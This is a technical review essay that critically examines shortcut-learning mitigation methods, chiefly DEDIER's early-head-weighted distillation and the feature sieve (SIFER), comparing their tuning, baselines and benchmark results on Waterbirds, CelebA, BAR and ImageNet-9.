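Tiwari and colleagues also varied the head's position on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy tended to fall as the head moved deeper, and heads at the ends of the first three stages all gave better results than one at the final stage. The positions selected by search on the other datasets fit this pattern: the earliest for CelebA and CivilComments, and the second for MultiNLI. These results are the paper's most direct evidence that depth matters for the trained student as well as for the diagnostic, although the full comparison was done only on Waterbirds.

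The evidence for using the confidence margin is weaker. Tiwari and colleagues present the margin as one of their two main innovations, but they do not report a run in which all errors get the same weight. Their sensitivity test on Waterbirds includes a setting with nearly equal weights. With $\beta = 4$, raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.9 raises an error's weight only from 50 to 54 when $\alpha = 0.01$, but from 3.5 to 44 when $\alpha = 0.5$. Worst-group accuracy was 90.3% at $\alpha = 0.01$ and 89.5% at $\alpha = 0.5$, and the three settings in between gave 90.3%, 88.9% and 90.8%. There is no trend, and the differences are not much larger than the half-point variation between runs. On this dataset, at least, knowing which examples the early head gets wrong seems to be enough.

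The size of the weights also mattered little for DEDIER. With $\alpha = 0.05$, worst-group accuracy stayed between 89.7% and 90.3% as the maximum weight rose from 20 to 90. DeTT was much more sensitive, reaching 76.6% with a factor of 5, 84.7% with 20 and 87.5% with 50. This may be because its unweighted baseline is less accurate. Without weights, DeTT is SimKD, which reaches only 71.4% on Waterbirds, while DEDIER is plain distillation, which reaches 84.9%.

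### What happens during training

Tiwari and colleagues tracked a full Waterbirds run and found that the average weights rose and fell with the early head's errors and its confidence in them. By the end, the student's final output had similar error rates on all four groups, even though the early head was still wrong most often on the conflicting groups. The CelebA run behaved similarly.

The student can therefore stop depending on the background even though the background is still easier to read from its early layers than the bird is. Lee and Lee saw a similar pattern in a teacher trained with Group DRO. In their two-dimensional plots of its features, images clustered by background in the shallowest layer they examined, and clearly by bird only in the last. DEDIER appears to work mainly by changing how the later layers use early features, whereas the feature sieve is designed to erase the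 shortcut from the early layers themselves.

This also qualifies the claim that the weights adapt to what the current student needs. They depend on the head's output rather than the student's final output, so a duck in a forest can keep a weight of around 50 long after the student has learned to classify it correctly. This may be useful because it stops the student from drifting back to the shortcut, but it also means early errors are a poor sign of how much the finished network relies on the shortcut.

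### Where the method still needs group labels

DEDIER's distillation step uses no group labels, but its teacher was trained with a group label on every training example. Tiwari and colleagues nevertheless describe DEDIER as working without group information in the training data. Their results table also lists the teacher as trained without group labels, even though the appendix gives Group DRO as its training method. DEDIER beats a Group DRO student on all four datasets, but this is less impressive than it looks because DEDIER had help from a larger model trained with the same kind of labels as that student.

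This arrangement could arise in practice. Lee and Lee suggest that the teacher may have learned from a labelled dataset that is no longer available at distillation, for example because of privacy rules. They also tested DeTT without such labels by training the teacher with Just Train Twice. The teacher's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was then 86.0%, and DeTT's fell from 87.5% to 77.0%. A small network trained directly with Just Train Twice reached 80.5%, so on Waterbirds distilling from the teacher was worse than training without one. Tiwari and colleagues report no such test for DEDIER.

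Tiwari and colleagues also used group labels for tuning, choosing the weight settings, head position, learning rate and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. This is unusually easy on Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues put half of each bird type on each background in the validation set. That set has about 130 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. With the training set's proportions, it would have about 14, and one more mistake would lower that group's accuracy by 7 points. Sagawa and colleagues expect tuning to be noisier with a skewed validation set.

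### Later work

Fasth and Singh tried to improve DEDIER on MultiNLI with a better measure of the head's uncertainty. They used a Laplace approximation, which treats the weights of the head's last layer as normally distributed rather than fixed, and averaged the head's predictions over samples of those weights. They then weighted each example by $e^{\beta H^{\alpha}}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Entropy rises with uncertainty, so this rule gives the largest weights to the least certain predictions, whereas DEDIER gives them to confident ones. The rule also applies to correct answers, not just wrong ones.

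They report a small gain in average accuracy over the original method, 83.5% against the 80.1% Tiwari and colleagues reported. Their teacher was better by almost the same amount, at 84.5% against 81.4%. A head on the third of the student's six layers gave 83.5% and one on the last layer gave 83.2%, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion about depth. Their results tables don't give worst-group accuracy, which DEDIER is meant to improve, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new weights help there.

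A broader study is less favourable to distillation. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) trained teachers and students of several sizes on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, using a range of debiasing methods that did not include DEDIER. Students generally relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did, especially when they were much smaller, and a larger teacher did not reliably help. Distilled students also did about as well on the hard test examples as networks of the same size trained without a teacher.

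This seems to conflict with Lee and Lee's Waterbirds results, where plain distillation beat a student trained directly with Group DRO by almost 4 points. The results may differ because Cheng and colleagues combined distillation with a debiasing objective in the same student, which they suspect makes training harder. Tiwari and colleagues did not test DEDIER's weights on the ordinary label loss without a teacher, which would help show what the teacher contributes.

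*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* instead changes what the student copies. It adds linear heads to the inner layers of both networks and trains the student to match the teacher's heads as well as its final output. In the paper's experiments, this prevented shortcut learning better than matching the final output alone. The teacher needs a small, carefully chosen set of images without the shortcut, which may be easier to obtain in a hospital than a group label for every scan.

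*Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) also supports matching inner layers. With misleading handwritten digits in half of the training images, the best layer-matching method stayed above 90% accuracy, while others lost up to 20 points. Plain output matching was less stable than the layer-matching methods when the shortcut was strong. In the Waterbirds results above, however, SimKD, which matches the teacher's final features, did 13.5 points worse than plain output matching on the worst group. On CelebA it did 4.6 points better.

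## The feature sieve: finding and erasing easy features

The feature sieve, which Tiwari and Shenoy also call SIFER (Sieving Features for Robust learning), tries to remove the shortcut from the early layers. It needs no teacher and, unlike DEDIER, weights all training images equally.

The method attaches an auxiliary head to the output of an inner block and alternates between two steps. In the identify step, the head learns to predict the label from the features the early blocks produce. In the erase step, the early blocks change so that the head can no longer predict the label. This is meant to make the later blocks learn to use harder features.

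### The two steps

In the identify step, the full network $f$ and the head $a$ learn from the same batch of images, both with ordinary cross-entropy (CE) on the true label:

$$L_{\text{main}} = \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y), \qquad L_{\text{head}} = \mathrm{CE}(a(g_d(x)), y).$$

The gradient of $L_{\text{main}}$ flows through the whole network, but the gradient of $L_{\text{head}}$ updates only the head. If it also updated the early blocks, they would strengthen the features that the sieve is meant to remove.

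In the erase step, the head's weights stay fixed. The forgetting loss is the cross-entropy between the head's class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k.$$

Its gradient passes through the fixed head and changes only the early blocks. If the head could change too, it could satisfy this loss by ignoring its input and giving every class the same probability, which would leave the features intact. The whole procedure looks like this:

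```
start from a network pretrained on ImageNet
for k = 1, 2, ..., N:
    draw a batch of images x with labels y
    h        = early_blocks(x)
    L_main   = CE(late_blocks(h), y)         # changes early and late blocks
    L_head   = CE(head(stop_gradient(h)), y) # changes the head only
    L        = α1 * L_main + α2 * L_head
    if k is a multiple of F:
        L_forget = CE(fixed_head(h), uniform) # changes early blocks only
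        L        = L + α3 * L_forget
    update the weights with the gradient of L
```

Tiwari and Shenoy's pseudocode adds up the same losses but omits the stopped gradient and the fixed head, which they describe only in the text. Implementing it literally would produce a different method, in which the head's label loss strengthens easy features and the head can lower the forgetting loss by changing its own weights, without those features being erased.

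The published pseudocode also applies both label losses in the batches where forgetting happens. In those batches, the early blocks receive two gradients that may conflict, because relying on a useful shortcut still lowers the main label loss. The early blocks can then relearn the erased features in all other batches, where only the main label loss acts on them, so "erasing" is closer to repeated suppression. Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that the two steps can interfere with each other, and they space out the erasures for this reason.

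### The forgetting loss on one image

Suppose the task is hair colour in CelebA, and the head gives a man's face a probability of 0.99 for "not blond" and 0.01 for "blond". The forgetting loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.99 + \ln 0.01) \approx 2.31.$$

The minimum of the erasing loss with two classes is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which the head reaches when it gives each class a probability of 0.5. The minimum grows with the number of classes. It is 2.30 for the ten animals of NICO, so a loss close to 2.30 on that dataset would mean that the head's output carried almost no information about the image.

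The calculation doesn't use the true hair colour, so a blond man and a dark-haired man with the same readout get the same loss. The sieve therefore acts on every confident readout, right or wrong, rather than singling out conflicting examples as DEDIER does.

To see which way the features move, take the gradient with respect to the score $z_k$ that the head gives class $k$ before it converts scores to probabilities:

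$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{forget}}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{K}.$$

This is $+0.49$ for "not blond" and $-0.49$ for "blond". Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the "not blond" score and raises the "blond" score by the same amount. The head is fixed, so the scores can change only if its input changes. For a simple linear head with one weight vector $w_k$ per class, the gradient with respect to that input is

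$$\sum_k \Big(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big) w_k = 0.49\,(w_{\text{not blond}} - w_{\text{blond}}).$$

If the head uses a value that responds to beards, for example, as evidence for "not blond", the early blocks learn to shrink that value on this face. A value with equal weight for both classes gets no gradient, so the sieve removes only what its head uses. The real heads consist of residual blocks, so the gradient takes a more complicated path, but the same limit applies.

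A uniform target fits best when the classes are equally common. In CelebA only about 15% of the training faces are blond, so a head with no useful information would learn to predict 0.85 and 0.15 for every face. Its forgetting loss would be 1.03, well above the minimum, and the early blocks would still receive a gradient. This is probably harmless, because the blocks can respond to a gradient that is the same for every face with a constant shift, which the head then learns to cancel. But the loss becomes a poor measure of how much the network has forgotten, so the class frequencies would be a better target.

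### What each setting controls

As in DEDIER, the head sits at the end of one of the first three stages, and its position determines which blocks the forgetting loss can change. A head that is placed later, or that has more residual blocks of its own, can find more complex features, which the sieve will then erase as well.

The forgetting weight $\alpha_3$ sets the strength of each erasure, and the interval $F$ sets the number of batches between erasures. A long interval gives the head time to find the features that are now easiest to read, but it also lets the early blocks restore the erased features. The weight $\alpha_2$ only scales how fast the head learns, because its gradient stops at the head.

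Tiwari and Shenoy fixed the main weight $\alpha_1$ at 10 and searched over $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ from 0.1 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, and over $F$ from 10 to 90 in steps of 10. The table lists the selected values for heads of two or four blocks. "Average strength" is $\alpha_3$ divided by $F$, as a share of $\alpha_1$. It is only a rough guide, because losses with equal weights can have gradients of very different sizes.

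| Dataset | Head after stage | $\alpha_2$ | $\alpha_3$ | $F$ | Average strength | Conflicting share of validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, validation from training images | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 70 | 0.6% | 0% |
| BAR, validation from test images | 2 | 1 | 3 | 30 | 1.0% | 100% |
| CelebA hair colour | 2 | 25 | 15 | 50 | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| NICO, animal part | 1 | 1 | 75 | 70 | 11% | 10% |
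| ImageNet-9 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 70 | 0.6% | 0% |

The selected positions don't clearly support the idea that shortcuts sit at the very start of the network. The search chose the earliest position only on NICO. On ImageNet-9 it chose the latest one available, after six of the eight blocks. CelebA is the only dataset on which both projects tuned a head, and there DEDIER's search chose the end of the first stage, while the sieve's chose the end of the second. These results are weak evidence either way, because the two methods use their heads for different purposes and a search can settle on one of several positions that work about equally well.

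### Validation accuracy in place of a definition

The algorithm does not define a simple feature explicitly. The head finds whatever features its position and capacity let it use to predict the label, and Tiwari and Shenoy choose all the settings by accuracy on validation images. They do this because a simple feature is sometimes the best predictor available, in which case a fixed rule against simple features would harm the classifier.

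This makes the choice of what to erase depend on the validation data. Settings that suppress the shortcut will score better if it fails on some validation images. But if the shortcut works as well there as it does in training, a network that relies on it will also score well, so validation accuracy gives no direct reason to erase it. This is the case for ImageNet-9 and for BAR with validation images taken from the training set. Any benefit of the sieve in these cases must come from something else that improves validation accuracy, such as less overfitting, or from the range of settings the search allowed.

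On CelebA, Tiwari and Shenoy tuned for validation accuracy averaged over the four combinations of hair colour and gender, so blond men count for a quarter of the score despite being rare. They needed a gender label for each validation image to calculate this average. Their statement that the sieve uses no knowledge of the shortcut is therefore true of training but not of tuning on this dataset.

Tiwari and Shenoy also argue that tuning makes the method safe. In the paper, they write that the search space includes "not-forgetting", so the sieve should at a minimum outperform standard training. Their 2024 summary makes the milder claim that it should be "at least as good as the baseline". However, the published search range doesn't include not-forgetting. The smallest forgetting weight is 0.1, on a logarithmic scale that cannot include zero, and the longest interval between erasures is 90 batches.

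The gap is small in practice. At the weakest possible setting, the average strength is about 0.01%, nearly sixty times less than the weakest setting in the table, so the result should be close to standard training. But a random search may never try a setting that weak. Even if it does, choosing the best run on validation images doesn't guarantee accuracy on test images where the shortcut fails. Adding a run with $\alpha_3 = 0$ would have made the first part of the claim true.

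### Earlier methods that fool a classifier

The forgetting loss has an almost exact precedent in domain adaptation, the problem of making a network trained on one source of images work on another. In *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015) used photographs of office objects from Amazon, a digital camera and a webcam. They trained an extra classifier to tell which source an image came from, and trained the network's layers to push that classifier's output toward equal probabilities for all sources. Their "domain confusion" loss is the forgetting loss with sources in place of classes. They also alternated between updating the classifier and updating the layers, holding the other fixed each time.

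*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) reaches a similar goal with a gradient reversal layer. This layer passes its input on unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-1$ in the backward pass. A single update then makes the extra classifier better at its task and makes the features from the layers below less useful for that task.

The table shows how the two losses would differ in their effect on the true class's score if the sieve's head had two classes.

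| Head's probability for the true class | Forgetting loss | Reversed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | down by 0.49 | down by 0.01 |
| 0.50 | no push | down by 0.50 |
| 0.01 | up by 0.49 | down by 0.99 |

Gradient reversal has little effect when the readout is confident and correct, as it is for an easy shortcut on aligned examples. It also keeps pushing the readout past 0.5 toward confident wrong answers. But a head that is reliably wrong still carries the information, because swapping its answers makes them right. In practice, the head keeps learning and would soon make this swap itself. The uniform target avoids this problem.

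The sieve differs from domain adaptation in what its head predicts. In domain adaptation, the head predicts the source of an image, such as whether a photograph of a mug came from Amazon. A network doesn't need that information to recognise the mug, so domain adaptation can in principle remove all of it without losing anything useful. The sieve's head predicts the label, and the network does need information about the label. In a ResNet, everything the later blocks receive passes through the point where the head is attached, so if all information about the label were removed there, the network's predictions would be no better than guesses. The sieve therefore has to keep the label decodable by the later blocks while preventing the head from decoding it, which can work only if the head is less capable of decoding it than the later blocks are.

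Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) had already predicted the label from an early layer in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. They applied one small classifier at every position of the layer's grid and used a reversed gradient to make all of its predictions fail. Each prediction depends on a small patch of the image, so the network loses colour and texture cues but can keep features that require combining patches, such as shapes that extend beyond a patch. This is a more specific idea of an easy feature than the sieve's. The sieve's head takes the whole grid as input, so it can also pick up a shortcut that is spread over the image.

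Wang and colleagues also tried different depths. On CIFAR-10 test images with altered colours and textures, a standard ResNet-50 averaged 63.9% accuracy. The basic penalty raised this to 66.3%, but applying the penalty at the second layer instead lowered it to 62.9%. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the second layer worked better. A standard AlexNet, an older and shallower network, averaged 67.0%, compared with 71.3% with the basic penalty and 72.1% with the penalty at the second layer. The best depth differed between the two datasets, which supports Tiwari and Shenoy's decision to tune it.

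In a workshop paper, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Joshi, Shah and Verma (2025) propose a modified sieve, a penalty on correlations between neurons to make them learn different features, and a feature-building technique called self-supervised augmentation. They report that the methods generalise on a custom dataset. Because the original sieve's results come from public benchmarks, this doesn't establish whether the modified sieve improves on it.

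### A fooled head may leave the information in place

All these methods measure success during training by whether one particular classifier fails. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how reliable that measure is. They trained networks on tweets to predict sentiment, or whether a tweet mentioned another user, and used a gradient reversal layer to hide the author's race, gender or age from an extra classifier. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

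The extra classifier's accuracy stayed around 50% throughout training, as if the information were gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. In the sentiment task, the new classifier predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for the extra classifier. On tweets that were not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

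| Task and hidden attribute | New classifier, ordinary training | New classifier, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some information about race but hardly any about gender and age. This difference was not apparent from the classifier's failure during training.

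The gradient in the CelebA example suggests how this can happen. Suppose the early blocks encode gender in two values, and the head has learned to use only one. The forgetting loss flattens that value and leaves the other alone. The head can switch to the other value in later batches, and the next erasure will then flatten it too, which is why the sieve repeats its steps. But the early blocks also keep changing, and the forgetting loss only requires that the current head can't read gender from them. Elazar and Goldberg's extra classifier also kept learning, and a new one was still more accurate.

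Elazar and Goldberg tried larger extra classifiers, heavier weights on the adversarial loss and groups of several classifiers. Each reduced the leak, but none eliminated it, and restarting the classifier every few epochs brought no further improvement. A stronger classifier is also riskier in the sieve than in their setup. Their classifier predicted an attribute the task didn't need, whereas a stronger head in the sieve would detect more of the core feature too, and the early blocks would then learn to suppress it along with the easy feature.

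Their experiments used text and a small recurrent network, so the size of the leak may be different for images. The sieve also may not need to remove the shortcut completely, because the later blocks may switch to the core feature once the shortcut becomes harder to use than the core feature. But near-uniform output from the head doesn't show that the shortcut is gone. Tiwari and Shenoy also measured how well a linear classifier could decode the shortcut, which is a better test, but a linear classifier can miss information that the later nonlinear blocks could still extract.

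## What the feature sieve changed in trained networks

Tiwari and Shenoy trained networks on CIFAR-MNIST with and without the sieve. During training, they fitted linear classifiers at different layers to measure how well the digit and the object in the photograph could be decoded. Under standard training, the digit dominated the later layers, while the object was partly decodable in the early layers and then became less so. With the sieve, the digit became harder to decode in the early layers and the object easier to decode in the later ones.

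The gain for the object is more informative than the fall in digit decodability. The forgetting loss directly targets whatever the head can read, so the fall mostly confirms that the optimisation worked. No term in that loss rewards object features, so their improvement suggests that the digit had been keeping them out of the later layers, as the crowding-out assumption predicts.

### Accuracy with one feature scrambled

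A network can contain a feature without using it, so Tiwari and Shenoy also scrambled one feature at a time in the test images. They did this for CIFAR-MNIST and for a version of Colour-MNIST with only zeros and ones, in which colour (red or green) matches the digit perfectly. They tuned the sieve twice on each dataset, scrambling a different feature in the validation images each time so that validation accuracy depended on the other one. The table gives accuracy in per cent with standard deviations, where guessing would score 50%.

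| Dataset and rewarded feature | Sieve, easy feature scrambled | Sieve, hard feature scrambled | Standard, easy feature scrambled | Standard, hard feature scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-MNIST, digit (hard) | 99.5 ±0.2 | 58.1 ±10.7 | 57.0 ±6.6 | 92.2 ±3.9 |
| Colour-MNIST, colour (easy) | 52.4 ±1.2 | 99.6 ±1.3 | 49.2 ±2.6 | 96.3 ±1.0 |
| CIFAR-MNIST, object (hard) | 62.4 ±4.6 | 48.9 ±1.9 | 58.1 ±1.6 | 100 |
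| CIFAR-MNIST, digit (easy) | 47.2 ±0.1 | 99.8 ±0.3 | 49.2 ±2.6 | 100 |

The feature sieve clearly succeeded on Colour-MNIST. With colour scrambled, the sieved network still classified 99.5% of the images correctly, compared with 57.0% for standard training. But the "hard" feature in this dataset, the difference between a 0 and a 1, is the "easy" feature in CIFAR-MNIST. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) describe it as linearly separable in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The sieve kept this feature on one dataset and removed it on the other, depending on which validation images guided the tuning. This is good evidence that the choice of validation images can control what the sieve removes, but the core feature in Colour-MNIST was very simple.

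On CIFAR-MNIST, where the core feature is harder, the sieved network no longer got useful information from the digit, but it also learned little about the object. Its accuracy fell to 48.9%, about chance, when the object was scrambled, and was 62.4% when the digit was scrambled. Its accuracy on unaltered images was probably also near 62%, since the digit no longer helped it, while a standard network classifies nearly all of them correctly.

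The improvement over standard training, from 58.1% to 62.4%, is about two standard errors if each figure averages five runs. The 58.1% baseline is also odd, because a network that scores 100% with random objects must be classifying every image by its digit, and so should score about 50% when the digits are randomly reassigned. The scrambling may have done something else, such as introducing digits the network had never seen, or one of the numbers may be a misprint. Against a baseline of 50%, the sieve's gain would be 12 points instead of 4.

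Even a score of 62.4% may not require features specific to vehicles. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on the digits alone, then fitted a new last layer to tell cars from trucks, and it reached 61.4%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different networks and the new last layer learned from balanced data. Still, generic edge and shape detectors learned from digits seem to be enough for a score in the low sixties.

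Tiwari and Shenoy stress that the sieve found the simple feature without anyone specifying which one it was. In the scrambling tests, however, the validation images supplied that information, because someone had to know which feature to scramble.

### Gender and hair colour in CelebA

Tiwari and Shenoy report the same pattern of suppression and enhancement on real images. In CelebA, the sieve should make gender harder to decode and hair colour easier. A fall in gender decodability would by itself be weak evidence that the sieve worked, because standard training can cause one too. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared features at the end of the network before and after standard training. Gender became less decodable in many of their CelebA models, while the decodability of the background in Waterbirds showed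 no consistent trend.

A lot of gender information nevertheless survives. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA hair colour and then fitted a linear classifier for gender to its final features. The classifier was right 93.2% of the time, while always answering "woman" would be right for about 58% of the training faces. This result is a reference point for the last layer of the network that Tiwari and Shenoy used, but not for the early layers, where the sieve acts.

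### Results on the benchmarks

The strongest competitors on the real-image benchmarks use different methods. DebiAN trains one network to discover biases and another to unlearn them. LWBC uses a committee of classifiers to find examples that conflict with the bias and give them more weight. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* trains a set of classifiers that must differ from one another. DecAug uses context labels to separate an object's features from those of its context. CaaM trains an attention mechanism on changing partitions of the data.

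The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations where Tiwari and Shenoy list them. For CelebA, it includes only competing methods that did not train on gender labels.

| Benchmark | Standard training | Nearest rival | Sieve | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, tuned on test images | 51.9 ±5.9 | DebiAN, 69.9 ±2.9 | 72.1 ±0.4 | 2.2 |
| BAR, tuned on training images | 35.3 ±0.5 | *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, 64.4 ±0.2 | 65.8 ±1.8 | 1.4 |
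| CelebA, mean of four groups | 70.3 ±0.4 | LWBC, 88.9 ±1.6 | 89.0 ±0.9 | 0.1 |
| CelebA, conflicting examples | 52.5 ±0.2 | LWBC, 87.2 ±1.1 | 88.0 ±1.3 | 0.8 |
| NICO, animal part | 75.9 | DecAug, 85.2 | 86.2 ±0.9 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet-9 | 90.8 ±0.6 | CaaM, 95.7 | 97.8 ±0.1 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9 ±1.1 | LWBC, 36.0 ±0.5 | 40.0 ±0.8 | 4.0 |

The sieve scores highest in every row, but only its ImageNet-A lead is clearly larger than the variation between runs of both methods. The ImageNet-9 lead is probably real too, although CaaM's figure has no spread. CelebA is effectively a tie, and EnD, which trained on gender labels, reached a group average of 91.2% there. On NICO, Tiwari and Shenoy set aside a method that scored 88.7% by searching for a better network architecture, because they consider it unfair to compare it with methods that leave the architecture unchanged.

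The headline gain on ImageNet-9 is also overstated. Tiwari and Shenoy report a 4% relative improvement over LWBC's 94.0%, but CaaM had already reached 95.7%. The relative gain over that best earlier result is 2.2%.

Even so, the sieve matches or beats methods that need more information during training, and it uses only a single network. On ImageNet-9, erasing easy features also didn't hurt accuracy on ordinary images, which had been an obvious concern about the method.

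Tiwari and Shenoy also show heat maps of the image regions that most affected the prediction. On six photographs, three from BAR and three from NICO, the sieved network relied mainly on the person or animal, while the standard one relied more on the surroundings. Six chosen examples can illustrate the effect but give little evidence of how common it is.

### Tuning on a fifth of the BAR test set

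BAR has no validation set, so for the 72.1% result Tiwari and Shenoy chose the settings using a fifth of the test images, about 131 of 654. All of these images break the usual pairing of action and place, so tuning on them could directly favor settings that suppressed the place. The competing methods in this part of the comparison also had such images for tuning, so the advantage isn't unique to the sieve, but someone facing an unknown shortcut would not have these images.

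The image sets are also small. If the final score came from the remaining 523 images, the lead over DebiAN is about 12 images. With only 131 validation images, sampling error alone would shift an accuracy near 72% by about 4 points in either direction, which makes it hard to tell whether a setting is good or scored well by chance.

When Tiwari and Shenoy instead held back a fifth of the training images for tuning, accuracy dropped to 65.8%. Part of that drop could come from training on about 390 fewer images. Tuning without test images is more realistic, and the sieve still scored higher than five of the eight methods tuned on them. It is hard to say why it does so well here, since relying on the place carries no penalty on these validation images.

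### Starting weights

A likely reason is pretraining. All the real-image experiments applied the sieve to a network already trained to classify ImageNet, and such a network can recognise many objects and body shapes before any training on BAR. The right baseline is therefore standard training from the same weights.

It is unclear whether the 35.3% baseline meets that condition, because Tiwari and Shenoy give neither its source nor its starting weights. Nam and colleagues published the 51.9% in the other half of the comparison when they introduced BAR. Other papers report much stronger results without any debiasing. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* put a plain two-layer classifier on top of a frozen ResNet-50 and got between 62.0% and 64.9%. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) reports 68.0% for standard training, though with conflicting examples making up 1% of the training images. The plain classifier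 in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) also beat the baselines in earlier papers.

Standard training on BAR has scored anywhere from 35% to 68%, a range many times larger than the sieve's lead over its rivals. Differences in data and network size explain some of this range, and starting weights plausibly explain much of the rest. The drops in score from one validation regime to the other also suggest that starting weights matter. Standard training lost 16.5 points and the method of Nam and colleagues lost 14.8, while *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, which uses frozen features, lost only 2.7. If the change of validation images were the whole explanation, these losses would probably be more alike. The first two methods may just be unusually sensitive to tuning, but different starting weights seem the simpler explanation.

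Tiwari and Shenoy's comparison shows how much the starting point can matter. One method they tested combines standard training with self-supervised learning, which learns features from images without labels, and has no debiasing step. On BAR it scored 60.9%, a gain of 25.6 points over the 35.3% baseline, compared with 30.4 points for the sieve. It gained 9.3 points on ImageNet-A, compared with the sieve's 15.1, and 10.2 points on the CelebA group average, compared with the sieve's 18.8.

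It is similarly unclear how much the sieve itself contributed to the ImageNet results, because its starting network had already trained on labelled pictures of the same kinds of object. At least one competing result comes from an earlier paper, since the scores for BagNet18, a network that sees only small patches, match those in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019). If the other baselines started from weaker weights, part of the sieve's 4-point lead on ImageNet-A comes from pretraining. Running the sieve's code with the forgetting loss switched off would separate the effect of the sieve from that of pretraining.

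### Whether core features were crowded out

The sieve is meant to help a network learn core features that the shortcut would otherwise keep from developing. If the shortcut does prevent this, a normally trained network should have poor core features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by freezing such a network and replacing its last linear layer with one fitted to held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. The earlier layers don't change, so any improvement has to come from features the network already had. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

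| Dataset and network | Starting weights | Original last layer | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| Coloured digits, 95% aligned, small network | random | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| Coloured digits, 99.5% aligned, small network | random | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| Coloured digits, 100% aligned, small network | random | 0.0 | 77.3 |

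Networks trained on Waterbirds and CelebA had learned the core features, but the last layer gave them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94.0% when they put the birds on plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The class scores for a full image were roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. That looks more like the network computing two features side by side than one feature displacing the other.

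Pretraining complicates this evidence as well. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer to a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, without training the rest of the network on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was already 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they also fine-tuned the network. Waterbirds is therefore a poor test of whether a shortcut can stop bird features from developing, because most of those features existed before training on it. The sieve's real-image experiments also began with ImageNet weights, so they have the same limitation.

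The coloured digits are more informative, because the network started from random weights. As the correlation between colour and digit rose from zero to 100%, the accuracy of the new last layer fell from 94.5% to 77.3%. The network lost some of its core features because of the shortcut, but far fewer than you would expect from its original score of zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran the same test on stacked images like those in CIFAR-MNIST, again starting from random weights. When the top digit was aligned in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could classify the lower half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. With perfect alignment, it still did well when the lower half was another digit or a piece of clothing. But for clothing, features from a network trained only on the top digits did about as well, so this doesn't show that the network had learned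 about clothes. At 100% alignment, the new layer clearly failed only when the digits were paired with cars and trucks.

Tiwari and Shenoy demonstrated crowding out on that pairing. Their decodability result fits this evidence, but it comes from an extreme case in which the shortcut predicts the label perfectly and is much easier to learn than the vehicles. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, the network learned the vehicles when the shortcut conflicted with the label in just 1% of the training images.

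Whether a feature is absent or only underweighted also affects how to interpret the benchmark scores. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues got 68.8% from standard training and 90.6% from Group DRO. After they refitted the last layer of both models, the scores were 91.1% and 90.0%, so Group DRO's advantage had come from how the last layer weighted the features. A higher score from the sieve could also come from last-layer weighting.

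The CelebA results don't show whether the sieve does more than refitting the last layer. Deng and colleagues refitted the last layer of a normally trained ResNet-18 on balanced data and got 80.6% on the worst group. A sieved ResNet-18 got 88.0% on conflicting examples and 89.0% averaged over the four groups, but its worst group could have scored well below either figure. The conflicting score seems to cover more than blond men. If it covered only them, the standard network's 52.5% would imply an average of 76% on the other three groups, which is implausibly low when standard training usually gets about 95% of CelebA images right. A fairer comparison would fit new last layers to sieved and standard networks with the same data.

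Refitting only the last layer partly corrects a network's bias toward texture. When shape and texture suggested different classes, a standard ImageNet network classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the last layer on images with altered textures, whereas training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%. Changing the earlier layers can therefore reduce texture bias further, which fits with the sieve's largest lead being on ImageNet-A.

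### Independent tests

There is little outside evidence on the sieve. Joshi and colleagues tested a modified version on their own dataset. *DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024) mentions the original among methods that identify biased examples by how early a network learns them, although the sieve doesn't sort examples.

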